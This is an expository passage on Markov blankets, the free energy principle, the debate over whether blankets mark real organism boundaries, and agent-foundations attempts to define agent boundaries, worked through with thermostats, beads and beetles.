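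The condition can fail under the main route to an exact blanket, the restriction on circulating flow that Friston, Da Costa and Parr proposed. With that restriction, once the other variables are known, external states do not depend on active states and internal states do not depend on sensory states. The average external state therefore depends only on the sensory state s, and the average internal state only on the active state a. In the earlier four-variable loop of perception and action, η̄ = s and μ̄ = a. If a is 0, the average internal state is 0 whether s is 1 or 2, but the average external state is 1 in one case and 2 in the other. No map from the average internal state to the average external state can exist, and adding internal variables would not help.

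Conditioning on the sensory state alone fixes this problem. In the same loop, the average external state given s is s and the average internal state is s/2, so σ(μ) = 2μ. This discards no information about the external state, because under the restriction active states carry none beyond what s carries. In the one-way ring with equal influences, both averages are (s + a)/4, so the map exists without this change.

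### Active states as controllers

Da Costa and colleagues extend the argument to action. For a given sensory state s, the average active state a and internal state μ minimise a weighted sum of squares that measures how far s, a and μ are from zero. They compare this to homeostasis and to the controllers that engineers use to hold a quantity at a target.

But the minimisation treats s as fixed, so it finds the action that usually accompanies s, whether or not that action corrects s. When the sensory state in the four-variable loop is 2, the active state averages 1, which pushes s further up. A thermostat like this would turn up the heating in a room that was already too warm. The sensory variable returns to zero only because its own decay is stronger than this push.

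In one of Da Costa and colleagues' simulations, the active variable appears to compensate for a disturbance. They attribute this to the solenoidal (circulating) flow of that particular system, so it does not follow from the system having a blanket.

### What the blanket contributes

The formula for σ contains the covariance of each side with b, but not the covariance between the two sides. Aguilera and colleagues conclude that the map does not depend on a blanket. The original three-variable system, in which b drives η and μ, confirms this because it has no blanket, yet both averages are b/2 and the map is again σ(μ) = μ.

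The variable in the middle doesn't have to be a boundary. In the symmetric system, b and μ influence each other directly, but one can still treat η as if it separated them. Given η, the average of b is 2η/3 and the average of μ is η/3, so doubling the average of μ gives the average of b.

Internal states can encode a belief without a blanket, but a blanket ensures that the belief uses all the information the system has. In the original system, a belief based on b alone leaves out the small amount of information that μ adds.

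### Average flow and changing averages

Inference is also a process, and the free energy principle describes internal states as moving downhill on free energy. Aguilera and colleagues argue that some derivations of this claim confuse two quantities. One is the average flow, which is the average rate of change of η over all the occasions when the blanket is in state b:

⟨f_η⟩_b = J_ηη η̄(b) + J_ηb b.

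The other is the rate at which the average η̄(b) changes as b itself moves:

dη̄/dt = Σ_ηb Σ_bb⁻¹ db/dt.

They can differ even in sign:

| When b = 2 | b drives η and μ (no blanket) | Mutual influence (exact blanket) |
|---|---|---|
| Average external state | 1 | 1 |
| Average flow of η | +1 | 0 |
| Expected rate of change of the average | −1 | −0.5 |

The zero in the last column is expected when no probability circulates between the groups. The average flow is then proportional to the average slope of surprisal in the η direction, with b held fixed. The slopes on either side of the peak cancel, so that average is zero for every b. Under the theory's own conditions, the average flow therefore contains no information about where the average is heading. Aguilera and colleagues also found that the average flow is zero in an approximation for weak coupling.

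They also simulated small systems with two external, two internal, one sensory and one active variable. For each, they constructed a variable that followed the average flow exactly and compared it with the true average external state. In the symmetric loop, the constructed variable drifted like a random walk, while the true average did not. They then tried conditions that favoured the theory, with very little noise and a blanket that had no influence on the outside. The two variables still drifted apart because small errors accumulated.

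Friston, Da Costa and Parr had already offered a weaker reading, in which inference "emerges only in expectation", as an average over many repetitions. Aguilera and colleagues reply that σ links average states but not average flows, which would need a different map. They also doubt that such averages explain much. A population may maximise its fitness on average, but this does not predict what any one animal will do next.

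They use a two-variable system to show that an average flow can mislead. The system spirals in towards a resting point, but its average flow for a fixed b points away from that point. This example is weaker evidence against the theory than the zero in the table, because it has circulation between the outside and the blanket, which the version of the theory they examine rules out.

There is a better version of the downhill claim. In the symmetric system, the equation for the internal state is

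dμ/dt = −(μ − b/2) + noise,

so apart from noise, μ always moves towards the value that encodes the right belief for the current b. In the original system it heads for b, which is twice the right value. When circulation between the groups is absent, internal states really do move towards the correct belief, though noise and the movement of b keep them from settling there.

Da Costa and colleagues also started simulated systems in very improbable blanket states and averaged the free energy over many runs. This average fell almost steadily, though it could rise temporarily where circulation was strong. They explain that it falls simply because free energy is low wherever the steady-state probability is high. Anything that returns to its usual condition after a disturbance will show the same decline, including a cup of tea that cools to room temperature.

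### Beads, stones and flames

If a blanket were enough for agency, some beads, pendulums, stones and flames would be agents. The symmetric system could describe three beads in a thick liquid. Springs connect the beads in a row and anchor the two end beads, and collisions with molecules supply the noise. By the argument above, the average position of one end bead encodes a belief about the other. Two undriven pendulums that affect each other only through a shared beam are similar. In a stone, the outer layers separate the interior from the air. Beck and Ramstead's detection algorithm even finds a boundary for a flame, which was Friston's original example of something without a blanket.

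Friston and colleagues respond, in their paper on path blankets, by dividing "particles", their word for things with a blanket of this kind, into types:

| Type | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Inert or active | An active particle has active states |
| Dissipative or conservative | Random fluctuations have a negligible effect on a conservative particle |
| Ordinary or strange | The active states of a strange particle do not directly influence its internal states |

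One proposal is to model agents as strange particles. The interior of a strange particle can register the particle's actions only through their effects on sensory states, so its beliefs have to cover those actions as well as the outside world. The particle then looks as if it chooses actions that keep its sensations within their usual range and reduce its uncertainty about its surroundings. In this proposal, "dissipative" means noisy, a fourth meaning beyond the three described earlier.

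The distinction between inert and active particles, they say, already "precludes any form of panpsychism", the view that mind is present in everything. They argue that we can learn about an interior, such as that of a black hole, only through active states, which inert particles lack, so nobody could check whether an inert particle infers anything. But this argument concerns only what we can observe, and leaves open whether inert particles perform inference. The same paper derives equations in which the interior of an inert particle works like a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the proposal of Da Costa and colleagues to test the theory by recording an organism's internal states, such as neural activity.

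The distinction between sensory and active states does not exclude stones either. Air strikes only a stone's outermost layer, which is therefore sensory, and the interior pushes on the next layer down, which is therefore active. A row of four beads qualifies in the same way.

The criterion for strange particles is more useful. It requires the interior to drive the active states without direct influence in return. At equilibrium every influence comes with one in return, so a system that meets the criterion must be out of equilibrium, as living things are. If the interior of a stone acts on an active layer, that layer acts back on the interior, so stones are ordinary, as are beads and undriven pendulums. A flame is also out of equilibrium, but it is probably ordinary too, because heat and gas move in both directions between its core and its edges.

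However, a thermostat meets this criterion. The room's temperature affects a sensor, the sensor controls a switch, the switch controls a heater, and the heater affects the switch only by warming the room. Few people would describe a thermostat as seeking information. Applied strictly, the criterion could also exclude animals, because working muscles warm the blood that flows to the brain, so active states directly influence internal ones. One can ignore such influences as irrelevant to behaviour, but the definition does not specify which influences are irrelevant.

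### Interpretations that must be consistent

*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) starts from the interpretation instead of the boundary. It defines a machine as a set of internal states, a set of possible inputs, and fixed probabilities for the next state given the current state and input. To interpret a machine, one supplies a model of a hidden world and assigns each internal state y a belief ψ(h | y), a probability distribution over the world's hidden states h.

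The interpretation is consistent if the beliefs change in accordance with Bayes' rule. When the hidden state does not change over time, this means that

ψ(h | y) φ(s | h) = ψ_S(s | y) ψ(h | y′)

for every state y′ that the machine can reach from y on input s. Here φ(s | h) is the probability of the input according to the model, and ψ_S(s | y) is its overall probability given the belief at y. A machine together with a consistent interpretation is a "reasoner".

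One example is a counter that goes up by one when it receives +1 and down by one when it receives −1. If the model contains two biased coins, one that produces +1 three quarters of the time and another that produces it a quarter of the time, a count of k means odds of 3ᵏ to 1 in favour of the first coin. A count of 2 therefore means 90% confidence in that coin. Each new input updates the odds exactly according to Bayes' rule.

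A machine can have several consistent interpretations. A second machine, for example, keeps separate tallies of the two inputs. It can be interpreted as estimating the unknown bias of a single coin or, if only the difference between the tallies is used, as deciding between the same two coins. After two +1s, the same internal state means either that the coin produces +1 an estimated 75% of the time or that the first coin is 90% likely. The machine's dynamics don't determine which interpretation is right, but Virgo and colleagues suggest that wider facts might, such as a designer's intentions or what evolution selected for.

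A reasoner can also be wrong about the world, because its interpretation depends only on its own dynamics. The first counter could still be interpreted as comparing two coins even if a clock produced its inputs. The free energy account instead derives beliefs from the true steady state, so wherever the map exists, the average internal state encodes the right distribution. If an organism moves somewhere new and reaches a new steady state, its average internal states will, by construction, encode correct beliefs about the new place. The account therefore rules out lasting mistakes, although one would expect a theory of belief to allow them.

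Virgo and colleagues' definition assumes only that the outside affects the machine's next state through the inputs alone. It does not require a steady state or a blanket between momentary states. In continuous time, they note, one has to condition on the whole course of the inputs between two moments, so the boundary they need is between histories.

Noise severely limits which interpretations pass the test. If the same input can take a machine from one state to either of two others, the interpretation must assign both the same belief, because Bayes' rule gives only one updated belief for an input the reasoner considers possible. If every state can follow every other on any input, all states must have the same belief, and the interpretation is trivial. Virgo and colleagues prove this for finite machines. The same reasoning seems to apply to the symmetric three-variable system, where noise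 can move μ from any value to any other in a short time. That system has an exact blanket and a synchronisation map, but no non-trivial interpretation of μ as a reasoner.

A noiseless interior can pass. Standard filtering theory allows many consistent interpretations of the running total from the section on histories, dM/dt = −M + b. For example, M could be tracking a quantity that wanders freely or one that keeps returning to zero. Since conservative particles also have almost no noise, the two accounts are closer for large systems than for small ones.

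Brains are noisy, so a realistic version of the test would have to allow approximate inference. Virgo and colleagues expect that similar consistency equations exist for approximate inference, but could not say whether the free energy principle satisfies such an equation. In other respects the test is lenient. A simple counter passes it, and a machine may do anything after an input that its assigned beliefs rule out. Virgo and colleagues also distinguish reasoners from agents, and suggest keeping the word "agent" for machines whose interpretation includes deliberate actions, and possibly goals, as well as beliefs.

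## Whether the boundary belongs to the world or to the model

Virgo and colleagues showed that a machine's dynamics do not always determine which interpretation of it is right. Markov blankets raise a similar problem because someone has to choose the variables that make them up, whereas a cell has a membrane whether or not anyone studies it. Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about whether the blanket in a model of an organism corresponds to a real boundary of the organism.

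### The case for real boundaries

*The Markov blankets of life* uses blankets to define the boundaries of living systems at every scale, from single cells to human beings. Each cell has a blanket, and cells can assemble into a larger system with its own blanket. A criterion that worked at every scale would be valuable, because a membrane or a skin marks a boundary at only one. Kirchhoff, Friston and colleagues conclude that every living system has a blanket. They also suggest that we can think of any system with a blanket as at least a rudimentary agent that acts to increase the evidence for its own existence.

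Friston later extended the idea from organisms to everything that exists, defining a "thing" as whatever has a Markov blanket. *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?* (2025) still uses this definition, and adds that the blanket couples the thing to its environment as well as separating the two. Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, supports the definition by arguing from physics that to be a physical thing is to be separable from everything else, and that separability requires some degree of conditional independence.

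### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, object that this literature uses one name for two ideas. They use "Pearl blanket" for the variables in a model that one needs to know to estimate another variable, and "Friston blanket" for a boundary in the world between an organism and its environment. They compare Pearl blankets to the contour lines on a map, which only help the reader, and Friston blankets to its rivers, which stand for real rivers. In their view, researchers have started to treat Pearl blankets as if they were Friston blankets.

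Pearl blankets and Friston blankets belong to different research programmes. In "inference with a model", a scientist or an organism uses a model to estimate something hidden, such as whether a watermelon is ripe from the sound it makes when knocked. They can use a Pearl blanket to identify which variables matter. In "inference within a model", a scientist models an organism and its surroundings as one network and interprets part of that network as inferring the state of the rest. Only the second programme needs Friston blankets, and Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the credibility of the first does not carry over to it.

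In a commentary published with their article, Friston replies that both kinds are ordinary Markov blankets, one applied to static networks and the other to changing systems. He agrees that the free energy principle uses them "to model the actual boundaries of living systems". In another commentary, Ramstead draws an analogy with the numbers 1 and 2, which are the same objects among the natural numbers, where nothing lies between them, and among the reals, where infinitely many numbers do.

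The analogy also supports the critics' case, because it shows that a theorem can hold in one setting and fail in the other, as Pearl's rule does. Even a definition that applies unchanged in both settings does not determine what the variables represent.

Alex Kiefer and Jakob Hohwy have a better reply. A blanket can represent a real pattern of independence without being a physical object, just as a contour line represents real height without being a line on the ground. This defends the reality of the independence well, but it does not show that the pattern coincides with the edge of an organism.

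### The hammer and the knee

Bruineberg and colleagues test that further step on the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's hammer can activate motor neurons in the patient's spinal cord, and so can a command from the patient's brain. The neurons make the leg move, but another person could also move it by kicking it. Pearl's rule gives a different blanket depending on which variable one treats as internal:

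| Internal variable | Its causes | Its effect | The effect's other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command from the brain | the patient's intention | spinal neurons | the hammer |
| Spinal neurons | the command and the hammer | leg movement | another person's kick |

In the first row, the doctor's hammer is part of the patient's blanket, and under Friston's partition it would count as one of the patient's sensory states. In the second row, another person's kick becomes one of the patient's active states.

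One could object that the network is too coarse. The hammer strikes a tendon, which stretches a muscle, and the muscle sends a signal to the spinal cord. If the network includes these steps, a nerve signal replaces the hammer in the blanket of the brain's command. Bruineberg and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the blanket has moved only because the modeller added variables. They quote the philosopher Michael Anderson, who argued in 2017 that a search for the cause closest to the brain ends with the chemicals at the nearest synapse.

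The refined blanket also lies inside the spinal cord, far from the skin. To get a blanket at the skin, the modeller would have to start by treating everything beneath the skin as internal, which assumes the boundary the method was supposed to find. Marco Facchin argues more generally that Pearl's rule finds the blanket of a given target, so someone must already have identified the target.

The example is limited because it is a static network without feedback. Casper Hesp argues that the problem disappears in some changing systems. If interactions are local and neighbouring variables change at sufficiently different speeds, anything that shares an effect with the target also influences the target directly, so remote items like the hammer are not part of the blanket. But an organism would have to meet these conditions, and they still do not determine which target to start from.

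### One system, many partitions

A single system has many Markov blankets because the modeller chooses which subsystems count as internal. Friston's primordial soup simulation has 128 subsystems, so there are about 1.4 trillion ways to choose eight internal ones. Pearl's rule assigns a blanket to every choice, though a widely scattered choice might leave little outside its blanket. Friston chose the eight most interconnected subsystems, and Bruineberg and colleagues consider the number eight mostly arbitrary.

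Defenders accept that one system has many partitions. *Parcels and particles* acknowledges a vast number, and Friston says in his commentary that none is privileged. He denies that this makes them arbitrary, because different partitions capture real structure at different scales, or different modules at the same scale. Kiefer and Hohwy likewise hold that a system contains many sets of dependencies, all real and some more interesting than others.

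This is a consistent form of realism. Once a modeller has chosen the variables and the internal states, whether a given set separates those states from the rest is a matter of fact, just as a river's depth is a matter of fact once a surveyor has chosen where to measure it. But every partition is equally real, so being real does not make any one of them the boundary of the organism. Kiefer and Hohwy come close to conceding this. They value the free energy principle for explaining how systems maintain their boundaries, and say that we can tell organisms from their environments "well enough without it".

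Kirchhoff and the philosopher Julian Kiverstein were more ambitious in 2021, when they proposed blankets as a precise criterion for where the mind ends. Hohwy has used blankets to argue that the mind stops at the skull, while the philosopher Andy Clark has used them to argue that its boundary can shift as a person engages with the world. Richard Menary and Alexander Gillett point out that the formalism is compatible with both positions and so cannot decide between them. Facchin adds that if "internal" simply means "inside the blanket", then everything making up the mind is internal by definition, which would satisfy neither side.

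A realist could select only those blankets whose contents minimise free energy. But Bruineberg and colleagues note that researchers have described even a Watt governor, the spinning device that regulates a steam engine, as minimising free energy.

### What realists and instrumentalists claim

Bruineberg and colleagues describe three interpretations of the claim that an organism has a Markov blanket. A literalist holds that the world itself is a network of the kind the mathematics describes. A realist holds that the blanket in the model represents a real boundary, perhaps only roughly. An instrumentalist holds that it is useful to model the organism as though it had a blanket.

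Literalists and realists both need premises beyond the mathematics. They have to justify their choice of variables and internal states, and explain why the result is the boundary of an organism and not of some arbitrary region. Comparing how well different networks fit the data does not solve this, because the best-fitting network depends on what was measured. For example, brain scans that average over many neurons cannot reveal a blanket around a single neuron.

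Kiverstein and Kirchhoff accuse the critics of a "literalist fallacy". They argue that a model can represent a boundary approximately without the organism literally having a blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues had already distinguished realism from literalism, so the accusation is not entirely fair. Kiverstein and Kirchhoff's own proposal is more useful. They say the modeller's choices are guided by an interest in explaining how living things produce and maintain their own boundaries. This is a good reason to choose one partition over another, but it comes from biology, which supports the critics' point that the mathematics is not enough on its own.

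In a commentary, Thomas Parr, one of Friston's co-authors, gives an example of such help. The example is a row of three beads separated by springs, much like the one described earlier, in which the middle bead is the blanket. Conditional independence alone would not make that bead a boundary in space. Two more conditions are needed, and both come from the physics of the beads. The three variables must be positions along the same line, and the beads must repel each other at close range so that they rarely pass one another. Parr concludes that a spatial boundary requires a special kind of model rather than a special kind of blanket.

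Lincoln Colling makes a similar point with pendulum clocks. Two clocks side by side on a wall can synchronise, but clocks on opposite walls do not. One cannot predict which clocks will synchronise from the equations for synchronised motion alone, without knowing that the wall carries vibrations between them. Likewise, a researcher who places a blanket at the skin or the skull has to explain what mechanism makes it the right place.

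Instrumentalists avoid these demands. Ramstead and colleagues wrote in 2019, "The claims we are making about the boundaries of cognitive systems are ontological", that is, about what exists. But in the 2022 commentary, Ramstead interprets the same project as building testable models of boundaries, and argues that the free energy principle is compatible with treating all scientific models as useful fictions. Inês Hipólito and Thomas van Es go further and reject the search for an objective boundary. Someone studying how a baseball player catches a ball needs to consider the player, the ball and the field, while someone studying the player's part in the game must also include the other players and the score.

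If the boundary is a fiction, it has to be useful for something. Matteo Colombo argues that it is unclear whether these models make new predictions or help scientists intervene successfully. Wiktor Rorot and colleagues add that finding an exact blanket requires a full description of the system's dynamics, and anyone who has that can already work out how the system will behave. They recommend approximate machine-learning methods for finding blankets in data.

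Jeff Beck, who later built the detection algorithm with Ramstead, suggests a use for blankets that does not depend on realism. If observations contain a blanket, one can ignore what is inside it and still predict what happens outside, as long as one keeps observing the blanket. That is why people who study larger objects can usually ignore the internal structure of protons. This also provides a practical test, because a proposed blanket fails if information about the inside improves the prediction.

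Bruineberg and colleagues draw a sharp line between a useful model and a claim about reality. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022) agrees that moving from one to the other is dangerous, but places them on a continuum. The examples above partly support this. Parr's beads have a boundary that is easy to identify with a physical object, whereas the boundary of a baseball player's activity depends heavily on what one wants to explain.

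### The "Markov blanket trick"

Vicente Raja and four colleagues made a more direct attack in *The Markov blanket trick* (2021). Ramstead summarises their main argument in three steps:

1. If the free energy principle describes a system, the system has a Markov blanket.
2. Some interesting systems do not have Markov blankets.
3. Therefore, the free energy principle does not describe those systems.

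Ramstead accepts that the conclusion follows but rejects the second step, citing Sakthivadivel's proof as showing that almost all sufficiently large systems have blankets in a weakened sense. On this view, the principle's enormous scope is a merit, because a theory of things ought to apply to every thing.

But Sakthivadivel's proof bounds only an average, which can be tiny even when the dependence across the blanket is large. And if every system had a blanket, that would only remove the objection. To conclude that the principle describes every system, Ramstead also needs the converse of the first step, that the principle describes any system with a blanket. He does hold this, but the four-variable loop of perception and action has an exact blanket and lacks the usual map from internal states to beliefs.

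In their commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues, Raja and three of the same co-authors add an argument about relations. Suppose an animal has to decide whether it can fit through a gap between two obstacles. A model of its environment could contain the positions of the obstacles or the width of the gap. The animal has to infer the width in the first case but can detect it in the second. The modeller has to choose one of these descriptions before looking for a blanket. Raja and colleagues also argue that opportunities for action, such as a gap the animal can pass through, depend on both the animal and its environment, so they seem to fall on both sides of any partition between the two.

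Ramstead answers the second point by suggesting that "internal" and "external" would be better called "tracking" and "tracked". When a brain monitors the heart, the heart is inside the body but external to the states that do the tracking. Relations between external states then pose no special difficulty. This answer works for the gap if only brain states count as internal, because the widths of the body and the gap are then both external. It doesn't work if the internal states include the whole body, as they would if the blanket were the animal's skin. Whichever boundary modellers draw, they still have to choose what to include in the environment.

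### Influences that bypass the boundary

Millidge and colleagues point out that some influences, such as X-rays and gravity, pass through an organism's supposed blanket and act directly on the interior, which is inconsistent with Friston's partition.

The primordial soup has a similar problem. Bruineberg and colleagues ask why Friston built the matrix of influences from electrochemical interactions alone, when the subsystems also push and pull each other mechanically. Two subsystems with no electrochemical influence on each other could still repel each other at close range. The matrix would omit this repulsion, so one subsystem could be classed as internal and the other as external. The guarantee that no external subsystem acts on an internal one therefore covers only electrochemical influences.

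A modeller could try to keep the partition by reclassifying as sensory every state that an outside influence reaches. But gravity acts on everything with mass, so no material part of the organism would remain internal. Ramstead instead proposes "soft" blankets, which do not seal the interior off completely.

The quality of this answer depends on how strongly η acts on μ without going through b. If η also acts directly on μ with strength 0.01 in the symmetric three-variable system, their partial correlation given b rises from zero to only about 0.005. A weak direct effect therefore leaves η and μ nearly independent given b, at least in a system with few variables.

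Gravity acts strongly on an organism but hardly varies while the organism stays in one place. A constant force can change the average state of the interior without making it depend statistically on anything outside, because a quantity that never changes carries no information. When the influence varies, the interior can depend on the outside in a way that bypasses the blanket. Turning a plant upside down immediately changes the direction in which gravity pulls on the contents of its cells, without any signal through the cell membranes. An X-ray source that switches on and off has the same kind of effect. The defenders' answer is reasonable for ordinary conditions, but a blanket that is good enough in one environment may not be in another.

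### Boundaries that replace their own material

Friston denies that a candle flame has a blanket because its particles are in constant flux, but Kathryn Nave points out that this reason also applies to cell membranes. A cell of the slime mould *Dictyostelium* replaces its entire membrane in an estimated four to ten minutes, and many enzymes last for much less time than the cell they are in. If a blanket consisted of particular molecules, it would disappear long before the organism died.

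Defenders can instead let the blanket follow a role that different molecules fill in turn. Ramstead says that soft blankets allow material turnover and may help with shifting boundaries like those of flames. Defenders can also define a blanket over histories. Beck and Ramstead's algorithm shows that a model can reassign material to and from a moving boundary.

These answers adequately address the simple version of the objection. A blanket's variables don't have to be molecules by definition. One could be the electrical charge across a patch of membrane, which has a value at every moment even though the molecules change. Nave accepts that a realist can define a blanket by its parts' roles, but asks how one identifies those roles while the material keeps changing. Anyone who has identified them already knows how the organism is organised, so it is unclear what the blanket adds.

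Nave's deeper objection is that a network with a fixed blanket describes how a structure limits what happens inside it, but not how those events produce the structure. When two pendulums connected by a beam stop swinging, the beam is still there to connect them if someone sets them in motion again. But a cell that stops working loses its membrane, because the cell's activity continually rebuilds it. Raja and colleagues likewise object that the free energy principle presupposes a boundary whose origin a theory of life should explain.

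Mads Dengsø, Ian Robertson and Axel Constant suggest taking processes such as metabolism as basic, and treating organism and environment as relatively stable products of the exchanges between them. Their proposal addresses the right problem but includes no equations. It would also make organisms seem more like flames, which last only as long as fuel and oxygen keep arriving. Nave welcomes that comparison and holds that cells are much more like candle flames than pendulums.

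## How agent foundations defines an agent's boundary

Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety research that tries to define mathematically what an agent is. Its researchers often start from Markov blankets too, but they want a boundary for practical reasons. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Andrew Critch (2022) lists eight open problems that a better definition would help with, including how to confine an AI system to a "box", how to build one that accepts correction, and how to limit its side effects. Critch also wants AI to respect the boundaries of humanity as a whole. Very different agents might agree on this norm, because one can define a boundary in terms of information and causation without mentioning anyone's values. In a conversation included in *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, Demski hoped for "a mathematical definition of 'trying not to violate another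 agent's boundary'" but knew of no framework that supplied one.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) addresses mistakes in safety analysis. To work out what an AI system has an incentive to do, analysts draw a diagram of who decides what, and they often assume the diagram is right. One common design has a "critic" that predicts the reward for each action and an "actor" that uses those predictions to choose actions. If the analyst doesn't treat the actor as an agent, the diagram wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence its reward.

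### Critch's directed blanket

Critch divides the state of the world into viscera (V), an active boundary (A), a passive boundary (P) and an environment (E), which correspond to Friston's internal, active, sensory and external states. Critch defines a living system as a part of the world that meets three conditions. Its boundary approximately separates the viscera from the environment. The active features of the boundary carry influence outward, and the passive ones carry it inward. The boundary and viscera together make decisions that maintain these conditions. Critch avoids the word "agent" here because many living things are not very agent-like.

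The world changes in steps, and each state depends only on the one before. With a prime marking the next step, two quantities measure how much the boundary leaks:

Infiltration = I(V′, A′; E | V, A, P)

Exfiltration = I(P′, E′; V | A, P, E)

I stands for conditional mutual information. Infiltration is the information the environment adds to a prediction of the system's next interior and actions, given the system's present state. Exfiltration is the same measure in the other direction. Critch averages each quantity over time or takes its maximum, and requires only that the result be small.

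Unlike the steady-state blanket of the free energy principle, this definition compares one moment with the next and conditions on the present interior as well as the boundary. The three-variable systems from earlier sections show how far the two can differ. Here μ is the viscera, η is the environment, and b is the whole boundary. The last column gives the total leakage per unit time when the steps are very short.

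| System | Partial correlation of η and μ given the present b | Leakage (nats per unit time) |
|---|---|---|
| b drives η and μ | 0.20 | 0 |
| b and each side influence each other | 0 | 0.06 |
| η and μ drive b | −0.14 | 0.21 |

Critch's measures detect no violation in the first system, which has no steady-state blanket, but they do detect one in the second, which has an exact steady-state blanket. The dependence in the first system comes from b's past, so nothing crosses the boundary within a single step. In the second system, b responds to both sides, so it is neither purely active nor purely passive. The measures are therefore much closer to the condition for a blanket between histories, which also doesn't require a steady state.

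In a comment on the post, Scott Garrabrant, whose theory of agents Critch draws on, doubted that real boundaries split neatly into active and passive parts. He thought some features might be controlled by both sides and others by neither. Critch suggested assigning each feature according to how much each side controls it. The last row of the table shows the limit of this solution, since the two sides control b equally and the leakage is 0.21 whichever label b receives.

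Critch describes a system's decisions with a rule that gives the probabilities of its next viscera and actions from V, A and P, ignoring the environment. The rule's error is the difference between these probabilities and the true ones. When the error is measured by average Kullback–Leibler divergence, one of the options in the post, the best possible rule's error equals the infiltration. A system therefore has an accurate decision rule only to the extent that its boundary holds. The decision rule also distinguishes crossing a boundary from violating it. When two single-celled paramecia open up to exchange DNA, each follows its own rule, so neither violates the other's boundary.

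However, the error measures how well a rule predicts the system, and a very simple rule can predict very well. The rule "stay as you are" accurately describes a stone's behavior for centuries and helps preserve its boundary. To exclude stones, Critch's definition needs a stricter idea of what a decision is.

Infiltration also depends on which histories one considers. Suppose a thermostat has a crack in its case that lets warm air reach the circuits directly. If the room's temperature never changes, knowing the environment's state doesn't improve any prediction, so the infiltration is zero. If someone opens a window and the temperature changes, the infiltration through the same crack is no longer zero.

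### Demski's moving agent

*Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (Demski, 2023) presents an objection from Sam Eisenstat. Suppose we model the world as a causal graph with a node for every small region of space at every moment. A Markov blanket is then a fixed set of nodes. If a beetle sits still or walks at a known speed in a known direction, the nodes at its surface form a tube through space and time, with the beetle inside.

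Now suppose the beetle turns left or right depending on where it smells food. A tube along the left-hand path contains only empty ground whenever the beetle goes right. A tube wide enough for both paths always contains the beetle, but also everything else in the area. No fixed set of nodes encloses only the beetle in both cases. Almost everything we would call an agent responds to stimuli in this way, so the objection applies to most of what the blanket was supposed to pick out.

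Watching which way the beetle goes doesn't help, because a blanket is a property of the probabilities before any values are known. Once all the values are known, every variable is trivially independent of the others. One could instead build a graph with a node for "the beetle, wherever it is", but that requires already having identified the beetle, which is what the blanket was supposed to do.

In the comments, the researcher John Wentworth replied that this notion of a blanket is too narrow. Demski had assumed a "structural" blanket, a set of nodes that cuts the graph in two. More generally, a blanket can be any random variable that makes two groups of variables independent. The temperature of the beetle's surface is a complicated function of the world's physical state, but it has a value wherever the beetle goes. Demski accepted this and added a note to the post saying that the argument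 had unnecessarily assumed that the blanket must relate nicely to a causal model.

Wentworth still thought that the simplest version of the idea didn't specify where the agent is. Demski was more concerned about causation. The arrows in a structural blanket show the direction of influence, but a variable computed from the whole state of the world doesn't automatically have a place among them. Critch needs those directions to tell inputs from outputs. Another commenter proposed a simplified causal model in which every intervention corresponds to an intervention on the underlying physics. Such a model would restore the directions, but someone would still have to find it.

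Critch's definition avoids the original objection because V, A, P and E are functions of the whole state and need not be regions of space. The beetle's position can therefore count as part of the environment. The legs, which are part of the active boundary, change the position, and the position determines which smells reach the passive boundary next. The influences then run in the directions the definition requires, but someone must first find functions that pick out the beetle.

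### Three other criteria, applied to a thermostat

Let X be a thermostat that turns a heater on below 19°C, turns it off above 21°C, and otherwise leaves it as it was. Let Y be the room.

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Causal blankets*, construct a boundary from any division of the world into two parts. They group together all histories of the room that lead to the same predictions about the thermostat's next state, and each group is one value of the sensory variable. This thermostat's sensory variable has three values: below 19°C, above 21°C and in between. They construct the active variable by grouping the thermostat's histories according to the predictions they lead to about the room. It has two values, heater on and heater off.

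They developed this alternative partly because a steady-state blanket leaves the interior no information about the outside beyond what the blanket's present state carries, whereas a person can remember a face from years ago that nothing in their senses or muscles currently reflects. Rosas and colleagues also repeat the overstated claim from *Parcels and particles* that strong dissipation is enough to produce a steady-state blanket.

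Rosas and colleagues prove that every two-part division has exactly one causal blanket, apart from relabelling. If X and Y change independently at each step given their pasts, their histories are independent given the blanket's history. Otherwise, the remaining dependence between their next states measures how poorly the division fits a perception-action loop. For example, a power cut that stopped the thermostat and a fan in the room at once would create such a dependence.

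We can't use this measure to decide where to divide the world, though. If every variable has its own independent noise, any division gets a perfect score of zero, including one that groups half the thermostat with half the room. A causal blanket describes what passes between two parts we have already chosen.

In *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) do want to find the division between an individual and its environment. They imagine visitors to another planet who have to recognise individuals without knowing whether life there has membranes. They start from the idea that an individual carries information from its past into its future, and they measure this in three ways. The last column assumes a draughty room that is equally likely to be cold, in between or hot at each step, whatever the heater does.

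| Measure | Formula | Thermostat (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Organismal individuality | I(X′; X) | 0.08 |
| Colonial individuality | I(X′; X \| Y) | 0.33 |
| Environmental determination | I(X′; Y \| X) | 0.92 |

The colonial figure is one third because the thermostat uses its memory only when the temperature is in the middle range, which happens a third of the time. The rest of the time, the room's temperature determines what the thermostat does.

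Organismal individuality can be misleading. Suppose a simpler switch has no memory and copies whether the room was cold or warm one step earlier. If the room stays the same 90% of the time, the switch scores 0.53 bits for organismal individuality and zero for colonial. Its state predicts its future state only because the room changes slowly. Krakauer and colleagues see a similar pattern in a two-unit model and interpret it as a system adapting to its environment, but that interpretation overstates what this switch does.

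The individuality measures don't find an exact edge either. As Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge, adding variables to the system never lowers either score, so the whole world scores at least as high as any organism in it. A precise boundary would require a penalty for size. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* (2025) applies the approach to simulated species. It counts a group as an individual if the group predicts its own future better than any of its parts, and if any addition would make the prediction worse. Plain mutual information can never meet the second condition, so this test also requires a penalty or some other adjustment for size.

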